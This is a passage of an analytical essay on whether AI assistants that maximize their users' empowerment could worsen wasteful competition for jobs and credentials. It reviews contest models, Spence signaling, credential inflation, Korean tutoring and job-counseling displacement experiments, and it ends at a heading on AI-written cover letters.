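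In the essay, Cannell asks whether such an AI would make people less interested in socializing, games and other "time sinks", and answers "Yes and no." Cannell thinks the AI could easily nudge people towards greater future empowerment, but also that much of what people find fun already serves empowerment, so some of it would survive. One commenter objected that the AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell agreed that a long-term view favors saving over spending, and that enjoyment and empowerment do conflict when someone eats an expensive meal at home alone. Cannell thinks a dinner with friends is different because it converts money into social standing.

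Cannell suggested two repairs. A designer could match the assistant's discount factor to the user's, but the empowerment plan would then drift away from what the user values. Or the assistant could learn the user's short-term preferences and use empowerment only for the long term. The second seems more promising, but it gives up part of empowerment's original appeal, which was that the assistant didn't have to learn what the user wants. It would now have to learn how much the user values an evening, because that determines how hard it should compete.

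Another possibility is to count free time, energy and health as options throughout the year. This would restrain the race, partly because the measure is logarithmic. Suppose the number of things a user could do in a week is proportional to their free hours. Going from 16 free hours to 15 lowers the measure by about 0.09 of a bit, but going from two to one lowers it by a full bit. So the fewer free hours the user had left, the more the measure would discourage the assistant from taking another.

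If all ten assistants in the contest counted costs at double their true value, each user would spend 4.5 and net 5.5. But if only one assistant did this, it would withdraw, and its user would get nothing while the other nine users netted 1.23 each. A measure like this also values free evenings only while they are uncommitted, so an assistant using it might advise against joining a choir that meets every Tuesday.

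### People overspend too

In laboratory contests of this kind, people usually spend more than the equilibrium amount, so an assistant that played the equilibrium could be an improvement. Even then, the ten applicants' combined spending would equal 90 percent of the prize's value.

There is no direct evidence on how language models compare with people in Tullock contests. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed fifteen studies that set models against human players or human benchmarks in strategic games, but none covered Tullock contests. In other games, models were often more cooperative than people or closer to the theoretical equilibrium. In one study, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 percent for people.

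Auctions are a closer comparison. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that people bid too much, whereas most models that erred bid too little. A reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, bid almost exactly at the equilibrium when bidders knew their own values.

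These results suggest that language models don't compete harder than people by default. But the auction study mostly used GPT-4o and other models that are now old, and it instructed them to do well in an auction. None of them had the objective of maximizing a user's empowerment, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of that objective.

Economists have also modelled races without AI. In *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, Hopkins and Kornienko (2004) studied people who care how their spending on one visible good ranks against other people's. What each person should spend depends on what everyone else spends, and in equilibrium everyone spends more on the good than is efficient. When the whole society gets richer, almost everyone spends more on the status good, and people are worse off at each level of income. In their 2002 version, they also find that the status good takes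 up a larger share of people's income as society gets richer.

That result compares someone who earns 40,000 in a poor society with someone who earns 40,000 in a rich one, where the same income gives a lower rank. It doesn't imply that growth makes everyone worse off, since most people in the richer society earn more. In *Status, Affluence, and Inequality*, Hopkins and Kornienko compared people of the same rank instead. Raising the incomes of the poorest made them better off, but it also increased competition and left people in the middle worse off, even if their own incomes had risen. An assistant that mainly helps the weakest applicants could have a similar effect on those in the middle.

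People can also overspend on something useful. Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, assumes that education really does make workers more productive. In one version of the model, a worker's pay is

A × exp(αc·y + (1 − α)c·(y − μ))

Here y is the worker's skill, μ is everyone's average skill, and A and c describe the technology. The number α, between 0 and 1, is how much pay depends on the worker's own skill, and 1 − α is how much it depends on being better than average. Kuhle has in mind technology firms with large monopoly profits, which go to whoever is slightly ahead.

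A student who studies more raises y but barely changes μ, so the student counts the full return c. When all students study more, μ rises with y, and the return is only αc. Each student therefore invests more than is best for the group whenever α is between 0 and 1. Elsewhere in the paper, Kuhle lets skill grow with the logarithm of spending. If we do the same here and set α and c to one half, students spend about two and a half times what is best for the group.

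Kuhle estimates that the incentive has also grown. For a worker with an IQ of 115, one more point was worth about $4,500 a year in 1975 and $16,600 in 2024, both in 2024 dollars. Kuhle used IQ as a stand-in for skill and fitted a curve to mean and median household incomes, so the figures are better evidence of widening incomes at the top than of the value of being cleverer.

Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, applies the idea directly to AI. The model covers pre-doctoral research assistants, who accept low pay in the hope that a professor's recommendation will get them into a top doctoral program. If AI makes all of them more productive, more of them earn strong recommendations. But the number of places is fixed, so each recommendation is worth less, and the research assistants may be no better off.

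This follows almost directly from assuming a fixed number of places, so the model adds little evidence of its own. One step also seems backwards. Wang states that once recommendations are worth less, wages must fall or stay the same to keep assistants willing to work, but wages should have to rise unless the work becomes easier. The text also refers to "the user's query", which looks like a leftover from a chatbot. The model's useful contribution is a testable prediction that applicants should have more co-authored papers than before, while the share who get into top programs stays flat.

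### Can people stay out, or learn something on the way?

People can refuse to take part. A user who nets −8 would do better to turn the assistant off and stay out of the race. If users left one by one, the rest would keep losing until only two remained, and those two would break even.

But users may not notice that they are losing. One of the ten gets the job and comes out 82 ahead, while the other nine lose 18 each. The winner will probably recommend the assistant, and the losers may blame bad luck. Someone who needs a job to pay the rent also can't realistically stay home.

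Weaker contestants often drop out on their own. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) shows that someone with relatively high costs will make no effort, because the others' efforts leave too little to gain. When ten people compete for the same prize, this happens once a person's cost per unit of effort is at least an eighth above the average of the other nine. But at least two people always stay in, because if only one were trying, a second could get a good chance of winning with very little effort.

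Discouragement also limits waste in longer contests. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) examines a tug-of-war, which a contestant wins by getting a certain number of rounds ahead. Contestants who fall behind get discouraged, and total effort stays well below the value of the prize however long the contest is. If the winner instead has to win many rounds in a row, one loss wipes out any lead, and total effort can come close to the value of the prize.

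Dropping out saves effort, but the people who drop out get nothing. Assistants could also bring them back in by making it easier to compete. Suppose ten people could compete for a prize worth 100, and each unit of effort costs 1 for two of them and 2 for the other eight. The eight stay out, and the two net 25 each. If assistants lower everyone's cost to 1, all ten compete and net 1 each. The eight are slightly better off and the competition is fairer, but the ten together now waste 90 percent of the prize instead of half.

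Weaker contestants may push hardest. In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) divide effort into creative work, which depends on expertise, and mechanical work, which anyone can do and AI makes much more productive. Both improve a contestant's score, but the employer only wants the creative kind. In their model, competition leads weaker contestants, but not the strongest, to put too much effort into mechanical work. If AI becomes capable enough, everyone relies on mechanical work and employers can no longer tell from the scores who is good.

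To test the model, they used a language model to count the creative and mechanical techniques in nearly 1,500 programs from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Stronger contestants used about 50 percent more creative techniques than weaker ones, though the paper's introduction puts the gap at roughly twofold. Both groups used about the same number of mechanical techniques. The competitions took place before ChatGPT, so the results support the part of the model where AI is weak but don't test whether scores stop being informative when AI is strong.

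Effort can also be worth something in itself. Suppose each unit costs an applicant 1 but teaches skills worth 0.5 to them. This ought to make the race less wasteful. In the model, though, it has the same effect as halving the cost: each applicant makes 18 units of effort, spends 18, gains 9 in skills and still nets 1. They respond to the benefit by competing more. (In the two-person credential game, learning left both people better off, but nobody there could go beyond the high credential.)

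The result is different when the effort benefits someone else. Suppose each unit of effort is worth 0.5 to future patients, and applicants ignore this benefit. Each applicant still makes 9 units of effort and nets 1, but the patients gain 45 in total. In *Some status games are worth playing*, Henderson recounts a related argument by the economist Roger Congleton, who disputed the common view that status games are always wasteful. Donors who compete to be the most generous in town may drain their own funds, but their money still pays for a new hospital wing.

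### Do saved hours become free time?

In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that technology would cut the working week to 15 hours within a century. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that this would be about 780 hours a year, while average hours in the countries covered by OECD figures ranged from about 1,330 to over 2,200 in 2024. The paper attributes the gap to a coordination problem, in which anyone who works less falls behind competitors who don't. That may be part of it, but people could also have worked longer because they wanted larger homes and better medical care.

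Research on AI itself gives conflicting answers. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used diaries from 2004 to 2023 in which about 124,000 Americans outside the technology sector recorded how they spent a day. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing its tasks with the text of AI patents. After ChatGPT came out, the working week of people in a highly exposed occupation (at the 75th percentile) rose by 3.75 hours relative to that of people in a less exposed one (at the 25th). Over the whole period, the gap associated with exposure to AI in general was 2.25 hours. The extra work replaced leisure, especially relaxing, socializing and traveling.

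Jiang and colleagues find support for three explanations. AI makes an hour of work more productive, it helps employers monitor their staff, and workers get too little of the gain to afford more time off. The effect was strongest where firms competed hard for customers and where workers had little bargaining power. The abstract calls this second condition a competitive labor market, but the test identifies places where a few employers dominate hiring. So the study is evidence that people don't automatically keep the time AI saves them, mostly because of employers and customers, but it doesn't show workers competing with each other for rank.

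The 3.75-hour estimate is also tentative. It rests on little more than a year of diaries after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, when many workers had hardly begun to use it. The researchers know how exposed each occupation was to AI, but not whether the person keeping the diary used it.

Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026). Those who had used generative AI at work in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Time saved had almost no correlation with change in output (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the saved time as leisure on the job.

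This is nearly the reverse of what happens in the ten-person contest, where making the work easier doubles what people produce and leaves the total burden on them unchanged. It is good evidence that people don't put every saved hour back into competition. But these are workers' own estimates, and the workers already had their jobs, so most of them weren't in a contest that week. The leisure also may not last. Suh and Oh expect that turning the savings into output will take organizational changes that reward people for producing more, and a manager who notices the spare time has a reason to make those changes.

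More recent American data also cast doubt on the longer workday. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that AI's positive effect on hours worked became much weaker after large language models arrived, whereas Jiang and colleagues found a large increase at that point. The two studies measure exposure to AI differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Ahn and Carollo also found that the rates at which workers found and switched jobs fell more among those highly exposed to AI. These workers might well compete harder for the remaining openings, but data on hours worked wouldn't include that effort, because they would apply for jobs outside working hours.

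## Do credentials lose value as more people hold them?

People start competing for jobs years before they apply, by staying in education. How much value credentials lose as more people get them depends on how much of their value comes from skill and how much from helping employers sort applicants.

### Education that teaches nothing

Economists often begin with the extreme case, in which education teaches nothing and still raises wages. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer hiring from two equally large groups of workers. Workers in one group produce 1, and workers in the other produce 2. The employer can't tell them apart before hiring, so it pays everyone the average, 1.5.

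Workers can get education before they apply, but it doesn't make anyone more productive. To get an amount y of education, less able workers spend y in time, effort and fees, while able workers spend y/2.

Now suppose the employer comes to believe that only able workers get at least a certain amount of education, y*. It pays 2 to anyone who has that much and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who got the education would net 2 − y*, and won't bother if that is less than 1. An able worker would net 2 − y*/2, and will get it if that is more than 1. Both conditions hold when

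1 < y* < 2

The employer's belief then turns out to be correct, so it has no reason to change it.

At the bottom of this range, where the requirement is 1, the able spend 0.5 on education and net 1.5, the same as they would have earned if nobody had any education. The less able drop from 1.5 to 1. At any higher requirement, both groups are worse off than they would be without education. At 1.9, for example, the able spend 0.95 and net only 1.05, although the employer learns nothing more than it did at 1. An able worker can't escape by skipping education, because the employer would assume they were less able and pay them 1.

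Able workers can gain from education if they are rare. If only one worker in five is able, the average wage without education is 1.2, so an able worker who nets 1.5 with it gains 0.3. But the less able drop from 1.2 to 1, and workers as a whole lose what the education cost. In lecture notes on the model, Autor (2016) concludes that a free market can produce too much information, because people may gain by revealing things about themselves even when society does not.

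The job does not determine where in the range the requirement settles. Spence points out that an employer could end up requiring 1.1 from men and 1.9 from equally able women, and never see evidence that it was wrong. Meeting the requirement would then cost able women 0.95 and able men 0.55 for the same wage.

### When assistance makes studying easier

Suppose everyone now gets an assistant that halves the cost of education, so that an amount y costs the less able y/2 and the able y/4. This is what each worker nets as the employer adjusts:

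| Situation | Education required | Able workers net | Less able workers net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Costs halve, employer hasn't noticed | 1 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Everyone has the credential, employer pays the average | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Employer doubles the requirement | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

At first the employer still pays 2 to anyone with one unit of education. A less able worker can get that education for 0.5 and net 1.5 instead of 1, so an assistant that assumed nobody else would change their behaviour would recommend it. But when all the less able workers do this, the employer is paying 2 to each of its workers, who produce 1.5 on average. It might respond by cutting everyone's pay to 1.5. The credential then no longer distinguishes more able workers from less able ones, but they all still need it, because an applicant without it would earn 1.

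The employer could instead raise the requirement to two units. Meeting it would cost the less able 1, so they would gain nothing by it. Each group would then net the same as at the start, but the able would get twice as much education.

The same thing happens with other costs. If a unit of education costs less able people *a* and able people *b*, the lowest requirement that separates them is 1/*a*, and meeting it costs able people *b*/*a*. Halving both costs doubles the requirement, so able people still spend *b*/*a*. Similarly, the ten applicants competing for one job each spent 9 no matter how far the cost of effort fell.

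The cost to the able does change when assistance helps one group more than the other. If it halves costs for the able alone, the requirement can stay at 1 and their cost falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If it helps the less able until both groups have the same costs, education stops working as a signal, because any amount worth getting for one group is worth getting for the other, so either everyone gets it or nobody does. *The More Abstract the Better?*, a paper on signaling, mentions that online education may lower costs relatively more for the less able. An AI tutor or an assistant that writes its user's essays might do the same, much as AI-written applications can make weak applicants look like strong ones.

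Workers can be better off when a credential stops signaling ability. If nobody gets any education, everyone in Spence's example earns 1.5, which is better for the less able and no worse for the able. But workers could also get stuck all getting the credential because everyone else does. It would then cost them up to 0.5 each, leaving them with as little as 1. Spence concludes that job requirements can persist even though they "convey no information" and serve no purpose.

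The model also leaves out the use of a signal to put people in jobs that suit them, an objection Spence accepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an able worker produces 3 in a difficult job and a less able one produces nothing. If the employer can't tell them apart, it can't get more than 1.5 per worker on average. If it can, it gets 3 from each able worker and 1 from each of the others, or 2 on average. But the wage gap is now 2, so it takes two units of education to keep the less able out, which cost each able worker a total of 1. Averaged over all workers, that is 0.5, which cancels the gain from better sorting. If studying cost the able a quarter of what it cost the less able, the signal would cost only 0.25 per worker, and losing it would leave people worse off on average.

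Cheaper education could even start a new race. Spence considers a case in which education comes only in blocks of one or three units. At the original costs, one unit doesn't deter the less able, and three units cost the able 1.5, which is more than the 1 they would gain in pay. So nobody studies, and everyone earns 1.5. If we halve the costs, three units cost the able 0.75 and the less able 1.5. If an employer then began to require three units, only able workers would get them. The able would net 1.25 and the less able 1, both less than the 1.5 they earned before costs fell.

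### Degree requirements for the same jobs

The best-known case that something like this has happened comes from the American sociologist Randall Collins, who argued in *The Credential Society* (1979) that jobs demand more schooling than they used to mainly because more applicants have it. In a 1971 article, he cited an estimate that changes in the mix of occupations explained only about 15 percent of the rise in American workers' schooling during the twentieth century. The rest happened within occupations, as when clerks with high-school diplomas replaced clerks without them.

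This is what credential inflation would look like. But a clerk in 1970 may have needed skills that a clerk in 1920 didn't, so some of that 85 percent could reflect more skilled work under the same job title.

In *Dismissed by Degrees* (2017), Fuller and Raman of Harvard Business School found that 67 percent of American job advertisements for production supervisors in 2015 asked for a college degree, but only 16 percent of people already in the job had one. Many employers they surveyed said that experienced workers without degrees performed as well as graduates, or nearly as well. This is fairly strong evidence that the work didn't require a degree, though a degree may be a reasonable substitute for experience in a new hire.

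Employers also ask for fewer qualifications when applicants are scarce. *Downskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2016) examined American online job advertisements from 2010 to 2014, during the recovery from a recession. When local unemployment fell by one percentage point, the share of advertisements asking for at least a bachelor's degree fell by about 0.27 percentage points. The jobs are unlikely to have become easier in four years, so employers seem to ask for degrees partly because they can get them. But the effect is small, since even a five-point fall in unemployment would lower the share by only about 1.4 points.

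The trend has since partly reversed. In January 2024, 17.8 percent of American job advertisements on Indeed asked for at least a four-year degree, down from 20.4 percent in 2019. The share that didn't mention formal education rose from 48 to 52 percent. Employers can still prefer applicants with degrees after dropping the requirement, and hiring has changed much less than advertisements have. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024) estimates that dropping degree requirements made a difference to fewer than one in 700 hires in the previous year.

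### Skill or signal?

On the human-capital view, education raises wages because it makes people more productive. Graduates' higher wages fit both this view and Spence's. The last year of a degree, when students get the diploma, usually raises pay by much more than the years before it, but this also fits both views. The larger increase could reflect the diploma's value as a signal, but people who finish a degree also differ from people who drop out just before the end. To separate the two explanations, researchers compare people who have learned the same amount but differ in whether they hold the credential.

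In *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000) estimated how much the GED itself raises earnings. Americans who leave high school early can earn this high school equivalency credential by passing a set of tests. States set different passing scores, so two people with the same score could pass in one state and fail in another. The credential raised earnings by 10 to 19 percent among young white dropouts, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect for minority dropouts.

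Ordinary high-school diplomas seem to have little value as signals. Some American states require students to pass an exit exam to get a diploma, and those who just pass know about as much as those who just fail. *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (Clark and Martorell, 2014) compared the later earnings of these two groups and found little evidence that the diploma made a difference. An earlier working paper (Martorell and Clark, 2010), which used records from Florida and Texas, ruled out an effect larger than five or six percent. A four percent effect would still matter to someone on a low wage, but it would be far smaller than the raw gap in earnings between people with and without a diploma.

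The results may be compatible. Someone who just fails the exit exam has usually spent as many years in school as someone who just passes, and can list those years on a job application. If employers look at the years, they learn little more from the diploma. A dropout has fewer years of school to list, so employers may learn more from an equivalency certificate. The exit-exam study is therefore good evidence about the diploma itself but weak evidence about schooling as a whole. Twelve years of school could still mostly signal persistence, even if the diploma adds nothing to that signal.

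In *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, Aryal, Bhuller and Lange (2021) tried to separate how much of the return to extra years of schooling comes from what students learn and how much comes from employers taking those years as a sign of ability. They used a Norwegian reform that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. An employer that doesn't know the law kept a young man in school pays for the ability it infers as well as for what he learned, while one that knows pays only for what he learned. The researchers compared central municipalities, where they assumed employers knew about the reform, with other municipalities, where they assumed employers didn't.

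One study estimated that an extra year of schooling raised a man's pay by 7.9 percent, with 70 percent of the increase due to higher productivity and 30 percent to signaling. It also found that employers quickly learn how good their workers are, which should make the signal matter less as a career goes on.

I think this is the most useful estimate we have, because it covers the whole return to a year of school, not just the certificate. But it relies on an assumption about what Norwegian employers knew, and covers only men and the last two years of basic schooling. The eighth year of school might well teach more and signal less than the fourth year of a degree.

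### When everyone has more skill

Even if education only taught skills, graduates' pay would fall as their number grew, because their skills would be less scarce. Economists often assume an elasticity of substitution of about 1.5, which means that when the ratio of graduates to other workers rises by 1 percent, graduates' relative pay falls by about two-thirds of a percent. If graduates earn 60 percent more than other workers, a 10 percent rise in the ratio would cut that premium to about 50 percent.

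As graduates become more common, their wages fall, while other workers become scarcer and their wages rise. If the change is small, other workers gain about as much as existing graduates lose, and whatever the new graduates add to output is an overall gain. Credential inflation looks similar, but in Spence's model the extra years of study produce nothing when employers raise their requirement.

A forecast made for one student can still be badly wrong for a whole generation, because pay falls as more people graduate. In *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (1998), Heckman, Lochner and Taber simulated a $500 increase in the subsidy for American college tuition. Attendance rose by about 5 percent when wages were held fixed, but by only about half of one percent when wages could adjust to the number of graduates (the "general equilibrium" of the title), because students expected a degree to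 pay less. However, the simulated students foresee future wages better than most 18-year-olds can.

In *Large-Scale Education Reform in General Equilibrium*, Khanna (2023) studied India's expansion of primary schooling in the 1990s by comparing districts on either side of a cut-off for extra funding. Khanna estimated that the return to a year of education was 13.4 percent and that the expansion's wider effects on the labor market had lowered returns by 6.6 percentage points.

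These estimates may not be reliable. Roodman (2023), in a comment on the paper, pointed out that four districts near the cut-off were missing from the data. When Roodman restored them and corrected the standard errors, the effects on schooling and wages were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Khanna published a response the same year. In a later version of Roodman's comment, restoring the districts cuts the effect on schooling by two-thirds and the effect on wages by a third, and the estimates lie within one standard error of zero.

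If the program barely changed how long children stayed in school, we can't use it to measure how more schooling affects wages. So we shouldn't give the Indian evidence much weight either way. We still have good reason to think that returns fall when everyone studies more, but we don't have a reliable estimate of how much.

### Private tutoring in Korea

South Korea comes closest to a visible educational arms race. Most schoolchildren attend private classes after school, often in institutes called *hagwons* that can stay open late into the evening. *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2023) reports that families spend an average of 9.2 percent of their income on education for each child, even though most children go to public schools. The poorest fifth spend 8.4 percent of their income per child on private education, compared with 5.1 percent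 for the richest fifth. Yet the returns to private education in Korea are low by international standards.

Families may spend heavily on education because they value it rather than because they are racing each other, so Kim and colleagues looked for evidence that families respond to each other's spending. Between 2009 and 2015, several provinces banned hagwon classes after 10 or 11 p.m. The bans mostly affected richer families, whose children were more likely to be in class that late. If poorer families in the same provinces also cut their spending, they were presumably responding to the richer ones.

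The researchers' estimates imply that when the richest 15 percent of families cut their spending on tutoring by 10 percent, families in the lower half cut theirs by around half a percentage point of household expenditure. Tutoring averaged about 6 percent of expenditure, so their tutoring budgets fell by about 8 percent, nearly as much as the richer families' did.

That is a very strong response, and the evidence for it is shaky. The effect is no longer statistically significant once the researchers allow for nationwide changes from year to year. They describe the link between the curfews and richer families' spending as strong in all six versions of the analysis, but in four of them the usual test statistic is below 10, a level commonly considered too low to rely on. Some poorer children also attended late classes, so the curfews may have affected their families directly. And if hagwons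 cut their fees after losing business from richer families, poorer families could have spent less because of the lower fees, rather than because richer families were spending less.

Kim and colleagues then built a model of how status concerns affect both tutoring and the number of children people have. Apart from a factor for the number of children, parents in the model get satisfaction from a child's education equal to

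log(h − χH)

Here h is the child's human capital, meaning the skills that determine later earnings, and H is a benchmark set by other people's children. The number χ measures how much parents care about how h compares with H, and it is zero if they don't care at all.

Even at the small value the researchers chose for χ, 0.078, the comparison makes a small improvement by a child exactly at the benchmark worth about 8 percent more to the parents than it would be otherwise. The increase is 18 percent for a child at half the benchmark and only 4 percent for one at twice the benchmark, so the comparison puts the most pressure on families whose children are behind. It also makes having children less rewarding, because part of what each child achieves only offsets what other children achieve.

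In the model, Korea's fertility would be 28 percent higher if parents didn't make this comparison. Among the poorest fifth of families, the share without children would fall from 5 percent to less than 1 percent. These effects depend heavily on the curfew study, because Kim and colleagues chose χ to reproduce the smallest of its six estimates. That choice makes the result more cautious, but the estimate doesn't account for nationwide changes from year to year.

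Tutoring in this model is partly a race, but it also raises children's human capital. When the researchers simulate a tax that reduces tutoring, later generations end up with fewer skills. Most of the results were similar in a version where parents care about a limited number of college places instead of comparing their children with others in general.

Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025), in *Policy Concerns in an Era of Low Fertility*, extend the argument to other countries. Among high-income countries, those where parents worry more about education and put more into parenting tend to have lower birth rates. Within the United States, birth rates are lower in regions with more competition for college. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and many other things differ between these places. Two of the three also worked on the Korean study, so their paper isn't an independent check on it.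 They also suggest that some private education may help children get into college without teaching them much, a possibility the Korean model mostly sets aside. If so, a tax on it would harm later generations less.

Tutoring in Korea declined in 2025 for the first time in years. Asia Business Daily reports that total spending rose from 23.4 trillion won in 2021 to a record 29.2 trillion in 2024. According to The Financial News' *Households Earning 8 Million Won a Month Spend 662,000 Won* (2026), spending fell 5.7 percent in 2025, to 27.5 trillion. The share of pupils with private lessons dropped from 80 to 75.7 percent.

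Among families who still participated, average spending rose by 2 percent, to 604,000 won per pupil a month, which a government statistician attributed to inflation. Total spending fell because there were fewer pupils and some families stopped participating. Participation fell by 5.3 percentage points among households earning less than 3 million won a month, but by only 2.6 points among those earning 8 million or more.

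We would expect this if weaker contestants were giving up, as they do in models of contests between unequal people. But poorer families may also have run short of money or found something better. The education ministry credits its own policies, including after-school programs, while The Financial News reports that a teachers' federation blames stagnant real incomes. One year of figures isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

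### How much of the return is positional?

For an ordinary year of schooling, the Norwegian estimate that signaling accounts for 30 percent of the return is a reasonable starting point. The exit-exam results are consistent with that figure or a lower one. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Case against Education* (2018) that the share is about 80 percent in the United States, partly because the final year of a degree pays so much. I put more weight on the Norwegian study, which tries to measure what employers pay for, than on an argument from graduates' pay. But nobody has a comparably direct estimate for university degrees, and a share above one half there wouldn't be surprising.

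The signaling share is also only a rough guide to the positional share. Some signaling is useful because it helps people find work that suits them, and skills can also be positional if people learn them to win one of a fixed number of places. This competition probably matters more for selective universities and Korean tutoring than for the eighth year of school, and none of these studies measures it directly.

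If we take the Norwegian numbers at face value, and ignore both the benefits of sorting and the fall in wages as skills spread, an assistant that considers only its own user will recommend another year of school whenever it costs less than 7.9 percent of later pay. If everyone follows the same advice, each of them gains only 5.5 percent. The advice therefore does harm only when the year costs between 5.5 and 7.9 percent. Below that range everyone still benefits, and above it the assistant wouldn't recommend the year. With Caplan's 80 percent and the same total return, the harmful range would begin at about 1.6 percent, and most of the extra schooling that assistants recommended could be wasted.

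## What happened when help with job hunting reached many people at once?

Researchers have run large experiments on competition for jobs. An unemployed person who gets expert help may find work sooner by taking a job that someone else would have got, which economists call a displacement effect. Most trials compare people who got help with similar people nearby who didn't, so displacement makes the help look more effective than it is. If 100 people with help take ten jobs from 100 people without it, the first group ends up 20 jobs ahead, although the total number of jobs hasn't changed.

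To measure displacement, researchers have to vary how many people in each town get help and compare whole towns. Teams in France, Denmark and Sweden have done this, and two other teams have studied a freelancing website where AI began writing people's cover letters. Each program served its own clients without regard to rival applicants, as an empowerment-maximizing assistant would, though none tried to maximize anyone's empowerment.

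### Job counseling in France

In 2007 the French Ministry of Labor decided to pay private agencies to find work for young graduates who had been unemployed for at least six months. An agency could earn up to 2,100 euros per person. It got 25 percent of its fee for enrolling someone, 40 percent when that person signed a contract for a job lasting more than six months, and the rest if they were still employed six months later. The fee was the same whether or not another graduate would otherwise have taken the job.

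Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, evaluated the program with two lotteries. The first set the share of eligible graduates in each of 235 local labor markets whom the agencies would offer help, which was none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. The second picked which graduates would get the offers. The markets where nobody got an offer show how graduates fared when none of their rivals had extra help.

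The ministry's researchers tried to survey 29,636 graduates eight months later and reached 21,431. The official lists of job seekers were out of date, so the sample included many people who had been working all along. The main results therefore cover the 11,806 people who didn't report having a job at the start.

In the markets where the program ran, graduates offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than graduates not offered it. But graduates not offered help in the same markets were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than graduates in markets without the program. So most of the apparent benefit came from losses among the people left out. Graduates offered help were only 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job than graduates in markets without the program, a difference that could easily be chance.

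That small average obscures a gain for the people who enrolled, who made up only 43 percent of the unemployed graduates with an offer. If the offer helped only those who enrolled, and displacement hit everyone equally, then people who enrolled gained about 3.7 points and everyone else lost 2.1. Each graduate would then have had a good reason to enroll, even if the program created hardly any jobs.

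The advantage also lasted no more than 12 months, according to a policy brief on the experiment by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials. The extra jobs were all on fixed-term contracts and did not lead to permanent ones.

The agencies' clients met advisers more often and got more help with their résumés, but they weren't significantly more likely to say that someone had put them in touch with a particular employer. Crépon and colleagues think the program may have worked mainly by keeping people motivated to search. This makes the program a reasonable stand-in for an assistant that gets its user to compete harder.

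Help with job hunting displaces nobody if employers create a job for every extra person ready to fill one, but if the number of jobs is fixed, everyone who gains a job takes it from someone else. Crépon and colleagues used a model between these extremes, in which firms hire more people when hiring gets easier, but each extra worker adds less to output because the firm's machines and managers are limited. The model predicts more displacement where jobs are scarce, and the researchers found significant displacement in high-unemployment areas after the 2008 recession began, but not elsewhere. J-PAL puts the loss to people who weren't offered help at 7.7 points in the most competitive job markets.

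The evidence is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The overall loss of 2.1 points is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. It came mostly from men, a difference the researchers hadn't expected and couldn't confidently explain. They also couldn't show that losses grew as the agencies helped more people, which is the most important question for a world with millions of assistants. Eligible graduates made up only about 19 percent of young job seekers, so raising coverage from a quarter of these graduates to three-quarters extended the offer to less than another 10 percent of young job seekers.

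The estimates also imply a net loss of stable jobs. If the agencies offer help to 50 out of 100 graduates, those 50 gain 0.2 stable jobs in total, while the other 50 lose about one. Counseling is very unlikely to have destroyed jobs, so the estimated loss is probably too large, the estimated gain too small, or both.

Crépon and colleagues review earlier studies with conflicting results. An evaluation of Britain's New Deal for unemployed young people found no significant effect on others in the same areas, and a study of an online job marketplace found little displacement. But a French training program helped participants less where more people took part, and a Danish experiment found hints of substantial losses among people who got no help. None of these studies randomly assigned how many people in each area got help, so the areas may have differed in other ways.

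A later Swedish experiment used lotteries at both levels. *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?* (Cheung, Egebark and colleagues, 2025) found that help reduced unemployment among the people who got it and displaced others. The help worked because caseworkers referred people to vacancies, which led them to apply to the most relevant jobs earlier. A previous version of the paper (2019) described the displacement as "substantial" and reported higher unemployment among people without help. Displacement is easier to believe than it would be from the French results alone, because the two experiments had similar designs and similar findings. Its size remains uncertain, and Cheung, Egebark and colleagues say that their overall verdict depends partly on how firms react.

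### Personalized advice in Denmark

The Danish program was closer to a software assistant because the help came from a web page. The public employment agency added a dashboard to its website showing job seekers vacancies that might suit them and other occupations they could try. Steffen Altmann and three colleagues describe the nationwide experiment in IZA World of Labor, a labor economics publication. The researchers varied the share of job seekers in each local market who saw the advice.

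Both kinds of advice raised recipients' earnings and working hours by more than 5 percent in markets where fewer than half of job seekers saw the advice. In markets where more than three-quarters saw it, recipients worked and earned about as much as the control group, and significantly less than people who got the same advice in low-coverage markets.

A pilot that reached a small share of job seekers would therefore have accurately measured the dashboard's effect on them, but using that result to predict the effect on everyone would have been badly wrong. This is the gap between measured and realized options, seen here in actual hours and pay. However, the comparison doesn't show that advice left people in the high-coverage markets worse off than they would have been with no advice at all.

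Altmann and colleagues looked at job applications to find out why the benefit faded. They concluded that the advice changed how job seekers competed for vacancies across occupations. Some of this may be a problem of coordination rather than a shortage of jobs. If a dashboard sends ten people to the same two of ten vacancies, at most two get hired, but all ten might be hired if it sends each to a different one. A single agency that runs every dashboard could spread people out in this way. This would be harder for ten separate assistants that each look for the best vacancy for their own user.

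### Cover letters at the click of a button

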